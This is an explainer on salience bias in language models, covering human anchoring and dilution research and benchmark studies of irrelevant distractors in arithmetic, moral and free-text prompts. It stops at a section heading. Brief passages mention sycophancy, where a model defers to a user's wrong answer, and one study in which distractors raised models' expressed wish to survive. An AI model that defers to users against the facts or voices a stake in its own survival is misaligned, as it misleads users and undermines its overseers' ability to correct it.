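# Salience bias in language models toward details mentioned in the prompt

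## What it means to give a detail too much weight

Salience bias in a language model is the tendency to give a detail more weight than its relevance warrants, because the prompt mentions it or because it stands out. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to a prompt, which is whatever text a user or a program supplies. In ordinary use, people explain more than they need to, paste in whole email threads and attach records compiled for another purpose. Much of this is irrelevant to the question, and if it affects the model's answer, the model will make mistakes that depend on what happened to be in the prompt.

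Suppose a model is given the prompt "The library lends books for 21 days. Priya borrows a book on 3 March. When is it due back?" The correct answer is 24 March, and it stays the same if this sentence is added before the question: "Last year her sister kept a library book for 10 days." The added sentence is an irrelevant detail, meaning that the correct answer is the same with or without it, and whether the number is 10 or 12. An irrelevant detail that an experimenter adds on purpose is called a distractor. If the model now sometimes answers 13 March, it has counted 10 days from 3 March instead of 21, and the distractor has influenced an answer it should not affect. A current model would very likely get such an easy question right, but the arithmetic makes the error simple to trace.

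The cause of such errors is still disputed. A detail might change the answer just by being in the prompt, or it might also have to look relevant, as a second loan period does in a question about loan periods.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The tokens go into the model along with anything else the system supplies, such as instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier turns of the conversation, or documents. All of this must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. The question and background reach the model as a single sequence, and it has to infer from the text which part is which.

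A language model uses the details in a prompt largely through attention, which lets each token draw information from related tokens elsewhere in the sequence. *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, from MIT News, explains that engineers often add a causal mask, so that a token can draw only on the tokens before it. Over many layers, information from details such as "21 days" and "3 March" moves towards the end of the text, where the answer has to begin. Training sets the strength of these connections, and nobody writes a rule that gives an irrelevant sentence zero weight. The standard attention formula gives every visible token some weight above zero, though a tiny weight may make no difference to the output.

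At the end of this process, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the whole computation. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, works the same way, except that its steps become part of the text it draws on. It may write that the sister's loan is irrelevant, but it may also write "10 days" in its steps and use that number later.

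### The counterfactual test

Call the question q, the detail d and a possible answer a. For someone who uses information properly, d is irrelevant to q when

P(a | q, d) = P(a | q)

for every answer a. In words, the probability of each answer is the same whether or not one knows the detail. Priya's due date passes this condition, since the sister's loan carries no information about it once the 21-day rule is on the page.

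In the counterfactual test, an experimenter applies the equation to a model by running the same prompt with one detail added, removed or changed, and comparing the answers. The output is partly random, so the experimenter has to run both versions many times or read the probabilities directly from the model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "13 March" a probability of 2% when the prompt doesn't mention the sister and 20% when it does. The odds of this wrong answer rise about twelvefold, from 0.02/0.98 (about 0.02) to 0.20/0.80 (0.25). The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.5, so the answer has gained about 2.5 in log-odds. Log-odds are useful here because questions start from different probabilities. The same gain would take an answer from 50% to 92%, or from 0.01% to 0.12%, though these look like very different effects in raw percentages.

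In the example, "24 March" could still be the most probable answer, at nearly 80%. A test that recorded only the model's top answer would then find no change, even though a user whose software samples from the model's probabilities would see the wrong date one time in five instead of one time in fifty. Some studies therefore use log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to words or answers, which can reveal shifts too small to change the top answer.

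A model can also overweight a detail that carries information. If the detail should raise the log-odds of an answer by 0.5 and the model's log-odds rise by 2.5, the excess is 2.0. Outside textbook problems, though, hardly anyone knows how large the shift should be. For an irrelevant detail it should be zero, so any systematic shift is excess. This is presumably why so much of the research uses irrelevant details, even though partly relevant ones are probably the more common problem in practice.

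### Anchoring and dilution in people

Psychologists ran counterfactual tests on people long before language models existed. In the best-known case, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each person to produce a number between 0 and 100. The person said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received a 10 and 45 in the group that received a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

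A number like this, which comes before an estimate but carries no information about the answer, is called an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. They found the same pattern when people produced the starting point themselves. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and didn't extrapolate far enough from the result.

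The same article contains a less famous experiment that is closer to the library prompt. People read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some heard that the group was 70% engineers, others that it was 30%. With no sketch, people gave the sensible answers, 0.7 and 0.3. Then they read about Dick, a 30-year-old married man of high ability, well liked by his colleagues. Tversky and Kahneman had written this sketch to contain nothing that separates engineers from lawyers, yet people now answered 0.5 in both groups. The sketch had lowered the probability in one group and raised it in the other by the same amount (about 0.85 in log-odds). No real information about Dick's profession could do that. After reading the sketch, people ignored the proportion of engineers, which was the one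 useful fact they had.

Anchoring pulls an answer towards the irrelevant detail. In Dick's case the detail favours no answer, but it weakens the effect of something informative. Psychologists call a close relative of this the dilution effect, and the classic study is by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981). As Tetlock and Boettger (1989) describe it in *Accountability*, people predicted a student's grade point average (the student's mean course grade, here on a scale up to 4.0) from the number of hours the student studied each week, either 3 or 31. They made strong predictions from that fact alone. When they also learned useless facts, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved back towards the average.

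Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates, adding a second scenario about a psychotherapy patient. The counterfactual test depends on the added facts being irrelevant, which experimenters can easily get wrong, so at least 80% of a pretest group had to judge each fact worthless for the prediction. Other pretests checked that the facts were still worthless in combination, and that people did not read them as signs of an average student. Predictions based on study hours alone were 0.575 grade points from the average, but additions like "Robert describes himself as a cheerful person" reduced the distance to 0.315.

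Dilution was worse among students who expected to explain their judgments in an interview afterwards. Their predictions went from 0.62 points away from the average to 0.11. Their notes suggest this was because they worked hard to find a use for irrelevant facts. One student took the fact that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and so of poor grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial.

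In people, dilution seems to be real for some judgments but doubtful for grade prediction, the judgment that made it famous. Tetlock and Boettger's study had only ten students in each condition. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered study of 796 people that found no dilution, and it is the better evidence on grades. *The Moral Dilution Effect*, however, reports four studies with 2,535 people in which irrelevant information made judgments of both good and bad characters less extreme.

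When an extra detail changes an answer, the answer given without it may be the mistaken one. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, people saw simple perceptual displays and gave likelihood ratios, that is, how many times more probable the evidence was under one hypothesis than under the other, so each judgment could be compared with the correct value. They judged the mixed evidence accurately but overrated the informative evidence on its own. Similarly, when a model answers two prompts differently, at least one answer is wrong, but without a known correct answer, the difference does not show that the extra detail caused the error.

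### Why a mention can be evidence

Prompts usually come from people who want something, and people do not usually mention details at random. On this view, it is reasonable to give a detail some weight because the user mentioned it, and part of what looks like bias is appropriate attention to what the user said.

The idea goes back to the philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that conversation is a cooperative activity in which people expect certain things of each other, including that they follow the maxim of relation, "Be relevant." Someone mixing a cake, for example, does not expect a helper to hand over a good book. In Grice's main example, A asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and B replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. A will wonder why B mentioned prison, and may conclude that the friend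 is the sort of person who gives in to temptation, though B has not said so. Grice also noted that a speaker who gives too much information may mislead hearers, because they will look for a point in the extra details.

Relevance theory, a later account of communication, keeps the expectation without the rules. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) defines information as relevant to someone to the extent that it leads to worthwhile conclusions for little mental effort, and argues that any deliberate act of communication carries a presumption that it is worth the audience's effort. For example, a host who happens to notice a guest's empty glass may conclude that the guest might like a drink. If the guest waves the glass at the host, the host can conclude that the guest would like one. The glass is equally empty in both cases, so the stronger conclusion comes from the display. *Conversational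 Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) recasts the theory in terms of probability and treats salience as a separate factor. How likely a piece of information is to influence someone depends partly on how credible it is and partly on how easily it comes to mind.

Tetlock and Boettger raised the objection to their own experiment. Since they had chosen to include the facts about Robert, a good Bayesian (someone who updates probabilities in line with the evidence) should have started from a high probability that those facts mattered.

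Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of detail matters to a question. Suppose also that writers mention such a detail 60% of the time when it matters and 20% of the time when it does not. Once the writer has mentioned it, the probability that it matters is

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%.

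So a mere mention has nearly doubled the probability, and the reader has done nothing irrational.

This argument depends on the gap between 60% and 20%, however. A database that prints every field it holds mentions a detail equally often whether or not it matters, so the probability stays at 30%. Even the 56% is only a reason to look for a connection, and it doesn't show which way the detail should change the answer. In the library prompt, a reader can look for a connection, find that the 21-day rule settles the matter, and disregard the sister. Grice's maxim is therefore a reason to consider the sister, but hardly an excuse for answering 13 March.

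Researchers have not settled whether people dilute their judgments for conversational reasons. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave people good or bad information about a product along with irrelevant facts, and found the usual dilution. The effect disappeared when they cast doubt on whether the normal rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data, found weak support at best, and proposed a motivational explanation. A reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), disputed that explanation. A purely conversational account also does not easily explain an earlier finding by Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, that irrelevant product information weakened people's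 beliefs even after they had acknowledged that it was irrelevant. Meyvis and Janiszewski proposed that shoppers look for confirmation that a product will do what they want, and count all other information as a failure to confirm.

For language models the argument is plausible but indirect. They learn from text that people wrote, mostly for readers, and the things a writer mentions in such text tend to matter, so a model could well pick up the pattern. Some evidence suggests that models can use pragmatic principles of this sort. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested models on 520 questions about irony, indirect requests and other implied meanings. Adding a summary of Grice's theory or of relevance theory to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 9.6 percentage points. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, now well behind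 the best, and the questions rewarded finding a hidden point but did not test whether a model can recognise that there is none.

### Experiments that answer the objection

An experiment can separate bias from reasonable listening if it removes the hint that a mention carries, or holds the hint constant.

Using random material removes the possibility that a detail got weight because the writer seemed to include it for a reason. The wheel of fortune is a fairly good example, since people watched the number come up by chance, although the question "higher or lower?" may still have made it seem like a serious candidate. With a model, an experimenter can insert random words that no sensible writer would have chosen as a clue. Contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to give higher probability to any word that has already appeared in its prompt, would show up even with these random words.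 Tetlock and Boettger similarly predicted that dilution in people should vanish when the added fact is too remote for anyone to fit into the story, such as methane storms on Jupiter. If methane storms change a model's answer about a library book, it is hard to argue that the model was trying to infer the writer's point.

Minimal pairs can hold constant the hint that comes from mentioning a detail. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ by one small edit that should, or should not, change the answer. Adding or deleting the sentence about the sister does not meet the objection, because that changes whether the detail is mentioned. Changing her loan from 10 days to 12 is better but not decisive, since a reader who took her loan as a clue would reasonably respond to its length. The strongest version keeps the tempting detail, and so any hint from mentioning it, in both prompts and edits the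 fact that settles the answer. In the car wash question, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away, the distance can stay the same while the errand changes from washing the car to something that does not need it there.

The simplest approach is to state in the prompt that the sentence about the sister has no bearing on the question, which cancels the presumption of relevance. A vaguer warning that some of the information may be irrelevant only weakens that presumption. Meyvis and Janiszewski found that information can affect shoppers' judgments even when they accept that it is useless, and the presumption of relevance can't easily explain such an effect.

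In the easiest design to build, an experimenter adds an on-topic sentence to an ordinary question, gives no warning, and counts the errors. Wrong answers are still errors if the question has a definite answer, and the result matters to anyone who relies on the model. But this design doesn't answer the objection, because it can't show whether the sentence caused errors simply by being there or by looking like a clue. Putting the extra material under a heading such as "Use the following information" makes the problem worse, because the heading is close to an instruction to use it.

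### Sycophancy and position bias

Sycophancy, or deference to a user's opinion, can produce the same wrong answer. If the user adds "I think it's due on 13 March" and the model agrees, the model may be following the user's belief rather than reacting to the mention of the date. A control prompt can include the same date without the opinion, for instance by noting that Priya's birthday is 13 March. If the wrong answer becomes more common with the opinion but not with the birthday, that suggests sycophancy.

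Position bias is the weight a model gives to information because of where it appears in the text. In an example from MIT News, a lawyer uses a model to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit, and the model is more likely to find it on the first or last pages than in the middle. Xinyi Wu and other researchers at MIT traced part of the effect to the causal mask, which favours the beginning of a text even when the data give no reason to, and found that additional attention layers amplify it. Training data also contribute. When the researchers varied the position of the correct answer in a text, retrieval was best at the start, worst around the middle and somewhat better again near the end. Position bias can therefore make a model miss relevant information even when the text contains no irrelevant detail. It can also distort a test of salience bias. If the distractor always appears in the same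 place, such as directly before the question, the test measures the effects of its content and its position together. The experimenter has to vary the position to separate them.

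## Experiments that add irrelevant text to a prompt

The most common counterfactual test for salience bias adds irrelevant text to a question that a model answers well. Researchers have done this with arithmetic problems, moral dilemmas, and open-ended sentence completions. A changed answer to an arithmetic problem is plainly an error, but a changed response to a dilemma, or a different job for a fictional character, is harder to judge.

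### One extra sentence in a word problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later work in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, and made many versions of each, adding one irrelevant sentence to every version. They named the new dataset GSM-IC, for "irrelevant context". In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. Just before the question, the researchers added that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer.

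Shi and colleagues wrote templates for the irrelevant sentences and varied three properties. A sentence could be on or off the problem's topic. It could mention a relative of someone in the problem, such as Claire's father, or a stranger. Its number could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem, or further away. They checked by hand that each sentence was acceptable English and did not change the answer. This produced 58,052 problems, and they used a sample of 4,000.

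The main model tested was code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. With a prompt that included one worked example, it solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an added irrelevant sentence. It solved every version it received for only 6 of the 100 problems. This is a demanding standard because each problem appeared in about 40 versions. Even a model with a 95% chance of solving each version independently would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

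The topic of the sentence mattered most. The model solved 63.1% of problems with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% with an off-topic one. Overlapping names lowered its accuracy by about 8 points and similar-sized numbers by about 4. A distractor did more harm when it looked relevant, but even an off-topic sentence seems to have lowered accuracy by 14 points. Part of that drop may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, which inflates the scores on the original wording, so almost any rewording might have lowered them.

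Some wrong answers used the irrelevant number in the calculation. In others, the model repeated the irrelevant sentence in its steps but did not calculate with it.

Newer models no longer show this drop in accuracy on GSM-IC. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 the hardest GSM-IC items, in which the irrelevant sentences are on topic and use overlapping names and similar numbers. Accuracy was high and did not change with the length of the models' reasoning. All three models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best. GSM-IC had been public for two years by then, so the models may have seen some of the problems in training, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large improvement.

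### Clauses that look like part of the sum

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the added text more tempting. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added a clause that seems to matter but does not. They called this set GSM-NoOp, because the clause calls for no operation. In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is

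44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190.

Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, calculated 88 for Sunday, subtracted the five small ones, and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models solved.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
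| Gemma2-27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. They noticed, for example, that models tended to turn any mention of a discount into a multiplication. The results also fit the conversational explanation. Nearly every number in a school arithmetic problem matters to the answer, so a model that expects a clause to have a purpose would subtract the small kiwis. The two explanations may be the same if the pattern in the training data is that writers mention what matters.

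Some of the items give models more reason to use the irrelevant detail than others do. One asks how much Liam should pay now for his school supplies, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct total is $291, since the question gives current prices, but o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90. However, "assuming that" normally introduces something the reader should use. Another item asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The answer is $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and answered $39, which would be right if the question were about the goods left over. Because Mirzadeh and colleagues chose clauses that look relevant, their results can't show what effect a clause would have merely by being present.

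Desi Ivanova and two co-authors disputed the same paper's statistics in 2025, arguing that scores on ordinary GSM8K problems and on the versions with new names and numbers did not differ significantly. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they model reasoning differently, but accepted that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions. The dispute hardly affects the kiwi result. GPT-4o scored 95% on both the original and the rewritten problems, and a fall from 95% to 63% is far too large to be sampling error.

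It is less clear how often people would make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and adults worse at solving problems, including one on arithmetic in inattentive children. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a grade-school student who understood the mathematics would not be confused by a change of names, but they offer this as an expectation rather than a finding. It would be useful to know how many twelve-year-olds subtract the small kiwis, because if many do, the clause is a trick question and the models' errors are weaker evidence of a difference between models and people.

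The scores in the table are from 2024, and the loss was already shrinking that year. The added clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and that of o1-preview, released a few months later, by 15.

### Up to fifteen distractors at once

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a program to write the problems in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* so that they could control the number of distractors exactly. The program creates a network of quantities and picks the chain of calculations that leads to the answer. It then adds other quantities, some of which depend on the chain but none of which are needed for the answer. Finally, it turns everything into sentences of the same form and shuffles them. In a simple example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has.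 The distractors give the numbers of other shops in other places. Nothing in the wording marks them as irrelevant, so a reader has to trace which quantities the answer depends on.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on their GSM-DC test (DC stands for "distracting context"), using 100 problems for each combination of settings. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

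The scoring is strict. A solution counts only if every equation in it is correct and uses only quantities that the model has already defined, in a format that the prompt teaches through five examples. Final answers, which are what a user would care about, stayed relatively accurate. GPT-4.1 scored only 26% with a single distractor, so the format presumably caused many of the failures. Fifteen extra sentences also make the problem longer and spread the useful sentences further apart, so some of the fall comes from the difficulty of finding information. Yang and colleagues compare their test to the flanker task, a classic experiment in which people identify a target more slowly and less accurately as distractors are added around it.

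Distractors did more harm on problems with more steps. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and δ measures how sensitive the model is to them. For Grok-3-Beta, they put δ at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The 0.49 figure is inconsistent with the accuracies they report, because an error rate that starts at 57% and grows as m^0.49 would pass 100% at the fourth distractor. The fall in accuracy from 43% to 19% implies an exponent of about 0.13.

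### Longer reasoning that returns to the distractor

Gema and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps a model ignore distractors. They used simple counting questions, such as "You have an apple and an orange. Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer was always 2. They inserted one to five distractors between the two sentences of each question. The distractors were either statements with numbers and probabilities or snippets of code that suggested other ways to count.

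With little or no reasoning, all the models tested were almost perfect on the version with numbers. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With code snippets, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the version with numbers. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

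The evidence that longer reasoning itself does harm is stronger for Opus 4 than for R1. Gema and colleagues either told the models how much to reason or set no length and compared shorter and longer answers to the same question. R1 got worse with longer reasoning only when no length was set, and difficulty with the question may have caused both the extra length and the errors. Opus 4 got worse under both conditions.

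One failure involved a prompt in which "you" have a board game and a video game, and the question is how many games you have. The prompt also includes a 13% probability that the games are imported, a friend's opinion that more than 38 games is highly unlikely, a 61% probability about who gave them, and a statement that the number of games is probably divisible by 2. Without reasoning, Opus 4 answered 2. With a large reasoning budget, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, which it wrote "might be hinting at something more complex". It also treated the word "Calculate" as a sign that counting was not enough. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

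If the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer, it was misled because it treated the percentages as if they had a purpose and tried to find it, not merely because they were in the prompt. Tetlock and Boettger's students did something similar when they expected to have to explain their predictions.

Gema and colleagues also tried distractors on unrelated subjects, including philosophy, cognitive biases and research on language models. Accuracy stayed close to perfect, falling by about 2 points at most. One distractor included the claim that 90% of models agree with the user's preference for a total of 4, which is a wrong answer to the question. This is some of the best evidence that the presence of a detail is not enough to change an answer, at least when the question is very easy.

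They also tested a case where the details carry some information, asking models to predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from a record of hours spent studying, sleeping, exercising and so on. Because the dataset contains the real grades, it shows how much weight each detail deserves. As models reasoned for longer, their predictions depended more on sleep and stress and less on study hours, and moved away from the real grades. For a student whose grade was 7.3, Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning and 6.7 with a little. With a lot of reasoning, it predicted between 4 and 5, largely because the record listed nine hours of physical activity a day, a striking number that the model gave far more weight than the data justified. Adding a few example records with their grades to the prompt largely removed the problem.

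### Documents, chat histories and filler words

Real prompts often contain whole documents and old conversations, which can harm performance more than a stray sentence does. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added such material to eleven existing tests covering questions about documents, difficult reasoning, social bias and other alignment topics, and customer-service tasks in which the model uses tools. They added either a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that another language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They filtered out passages that turned out to help.

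Lee and colleagues reported that average scores fell by up to 80.6%, but they used the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. The model with the 80.6% fall, the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 0.8 on one of the customer-service tests. Its fall is 45% with an ordinary average over the eleven tests. The table gives ordinary averages, calculated from the published scores.

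| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

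Look-alike passages lowered every model's score the most, by 16 to 23 points. Random material lowered scores by 6 to 14 points, which seems to contradict the finding that off-topic distractors have almost no effect.

There are a few possible reasons for the difference. Lee and colleagues used hard tests, and irrelevant text more easily causes errors when a model can barely do the task than when it is counting two pieces of fruit. They also added far more text, so the length of the prompt may have caused some of the drop, regardless of content. And an old chat is less clearly irrelevant to a model in the middle of a conversation. On the retail customer-service test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8 to 70.4 with a random document but to 40.0 with a random chat, plausibly because the model treated the chat as part of its conversation with the customer, as it normally would with earlier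 turns.

Lee and colleagues also claim that random text can make a model misaligned, meaning that it stops behaving as its developers intended, but their main evidence doesn't match their own table of scores. They say random distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. In the table, those lower scores are for the look-alike passages, and the scores with random documents are 90.0 and 87.0. A test of whether models express a wish to survive supports the claim better. On that test, a random chat lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

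They also found that models with access to tools such as search did better than models without them on clean prompts, but worse once distractors were present. Accuracy also fell as the models' reasoning grew longer, as it had in the counting questions. The models in the table are all at least a generation old, so the size of the losses may well differ for current models.

Conversational filler seems harmless. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added phrases such as "um" and "you know" to questions from four tests, and accuracy barely changed. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, solved 84.5% of GSM8K problems without filler and 84.0% with it. Typing errors were much more damaging. With one letter mistyped in a tenth of the words, the same model solved 70.6%. Typing errors also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a much newer and stronger model, from 90.8%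 to 81.5% across the four tests, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with its reasoning mode on.

Typing errors damage words that the model needs but add no details to the prompt, so their effect is not salience bias. Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to misspelled words being split into unusual tokens. The filler result is more relevant, because "um" adds text without adding anything to interpret. A model that reacted to any added text would presumably have reacted to "um" as well.

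### Moral judgments after a bad smell

Moral psychologists have long debated whether trivial circumstances affect how people behave. In one well-known experiment, shoppers were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls, and in another, people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics have questioned how sound such experiments are. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took no side in that debate but used the idea to test language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*

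The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images as distractors, with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items in each set. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work and an unpleasant one a foul smell. An unpleasant image might show garbage. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, which could reasonably excuse someone from a duty. They put each text before a moral scenario, often separating the two with the word "Later".

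Shaw and colleagues measured probabilities as well as final answers. In their main test, the model chose between two actions, labelled A and B, and they recorded the probability it gave to each. They repeated every scenario with the labels swapped and averaged the results, so that a preference for the letter A would cancel out. They reported the average size of the shift in probability, ignoring its direction, and the net shift towards or away from the action that follows common moral rules.

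Text distractors shifted the probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average in scenarios with no clearly right action, such as deciding whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. Shifts were usually smaller where one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. The models may not have been better at ignoring distractors in the clear cases, since the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it starts near 100%.

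The most worrying result comes from the clear cases. Llama-3.2-3B gave the better action a probability about 30 points lower after an unpleasant text about a foul smell than with no text at all. Most of this drop can't be due to the unpleasantness, because no model's probability was more than 9 points lower after the unpleasant text than after a neutral one about getting ready for work. The neutral text alone must therefore have lowered the Llama model's probability by about 20 points. This looks like an effect of the mere presence of extra text, though in a very small model.

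Judgments of other people followed a different pattern. Shaw and colleagues asked models whether everyday actions were good, acceptable or wrong, and placed the distractor in the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's instructions. For Gemma-3-4B, an unpleasant text raised the probability of "wrong" by 48 points compared with no text and by 53 compared with a neutral text, so the content clearly made the difference. In a third test, on long posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, distractors still shifted the verdicts, but in no consistent direction.

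Images had similar but weaker effects. In the scenarios with no clear answer, they shifted probabilities by 7 to 17 points. These tests used small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen that accept images.

Among the models that read the texts, the Llama and Gemma models produced the largest shifts and GPT-4.1 the smallest. GPT-4.1 was also by far the most capable, so the effect may shrink as models improve. However, some larger models were more sensitive than smaller ones from the same family. Neither turning on reasoning in Qwen3-4B nor telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances helped much.

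The reasoning from Qwen3-4B suggests why irrelevant text can affect its answers to moral dilemmas. After a text about a messy roommate, it wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood", then considered what a person in that state would probably do. The model had linked the distractor to the dilemma. The question was what to do, but the model was answering how people behave, and a bad mood is relevant to that. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context, so they cannot be sure that their distractors are irrelevant in every case.

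### Details that leak into free text

Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage, meaning that a word in the prompt influences the output through its associations when it should not. In other examples, a model told that a man likes koalas gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves, and a request for a recipe for a blue pan produced blueberry pancakes.

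These prompts have no wrong answers, so Gonen and colleagues scored them by comparing outputs. They wrote 109 prompts, each with a control version that lacks the word suspected of influencing the output, such as "He works as a". They used text-similarity software to measure which of the two outputs was closer in meaning to that word. The leak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the output from the full prompt was closer, with ties counted as half. A model that does not leak should score about 50%.

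All 13 models, three GPT models and ten versions of Llama, scored above that. Their leak rates ran from 67% to 78% on one similarity measure. A leak rate of 75% could occur with only half of all outputs leaking, if the other half split evenly.

Because similarity software can make mistakes, Gonen and colleagues also asked two native English speakers, who did not know the study's purpose, to compare the outputs of two of the models. For Llama3-70B, the human judgments gave a leak rate of 67%, while the software gave 71% to 77%. The two people mostly agreed with each other but only moderately with the software. So the leakage is real, but the automatic scores probably overstate it somewhat. The check did not test how people would complete the prompts themselves.

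People might well complete some of these prompts the same way. Someone continuing "He likes yellow. He works as a" has only one fact to go on, and a writer who mentions yellow presumably wants it to matter. Psychologists also found that people respond differently to a word after reading a related one, which they call semantic priming. Versions of Llama trained to follow instructions generally leaked details from the prompt into their answers more than versions without that training. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards specific answers over generic ones, and "school bus driver" is more specific than "teacher".

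The completions of prompts with idioms are harder to explain as cooperative reading. One prompt says that a woman "got cold feet" when her turn to speak came, and that she stayed at home a day later because she hurt a part of her body, which the model has to name. GPT-4o answered "ankle". In another, a woman gives a man "the green light" for a project, and the model has to give the colour of the envelope in which he later sends out invitations. GPT-3.5 made it bright green. Neither idiom refers to actual feet or to the colour green, so a reader trying to work out the writer's point would have no reason to use the literal meaning, unless they suspected a pun. The words seem to have influenced the output just by appearing in the prompt, at least in these models from 2024 and earlier.

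## Everyday choices where a stated detail hides an unstated requirement

The questions in the experiments with added text were complete without the distractor, but people leave facts out of many everyday questions because they expect the listener to know them. A model can then base its answer on a detail they do state, even when an unstated fact makes that detail irrelevant.

### The car wash question

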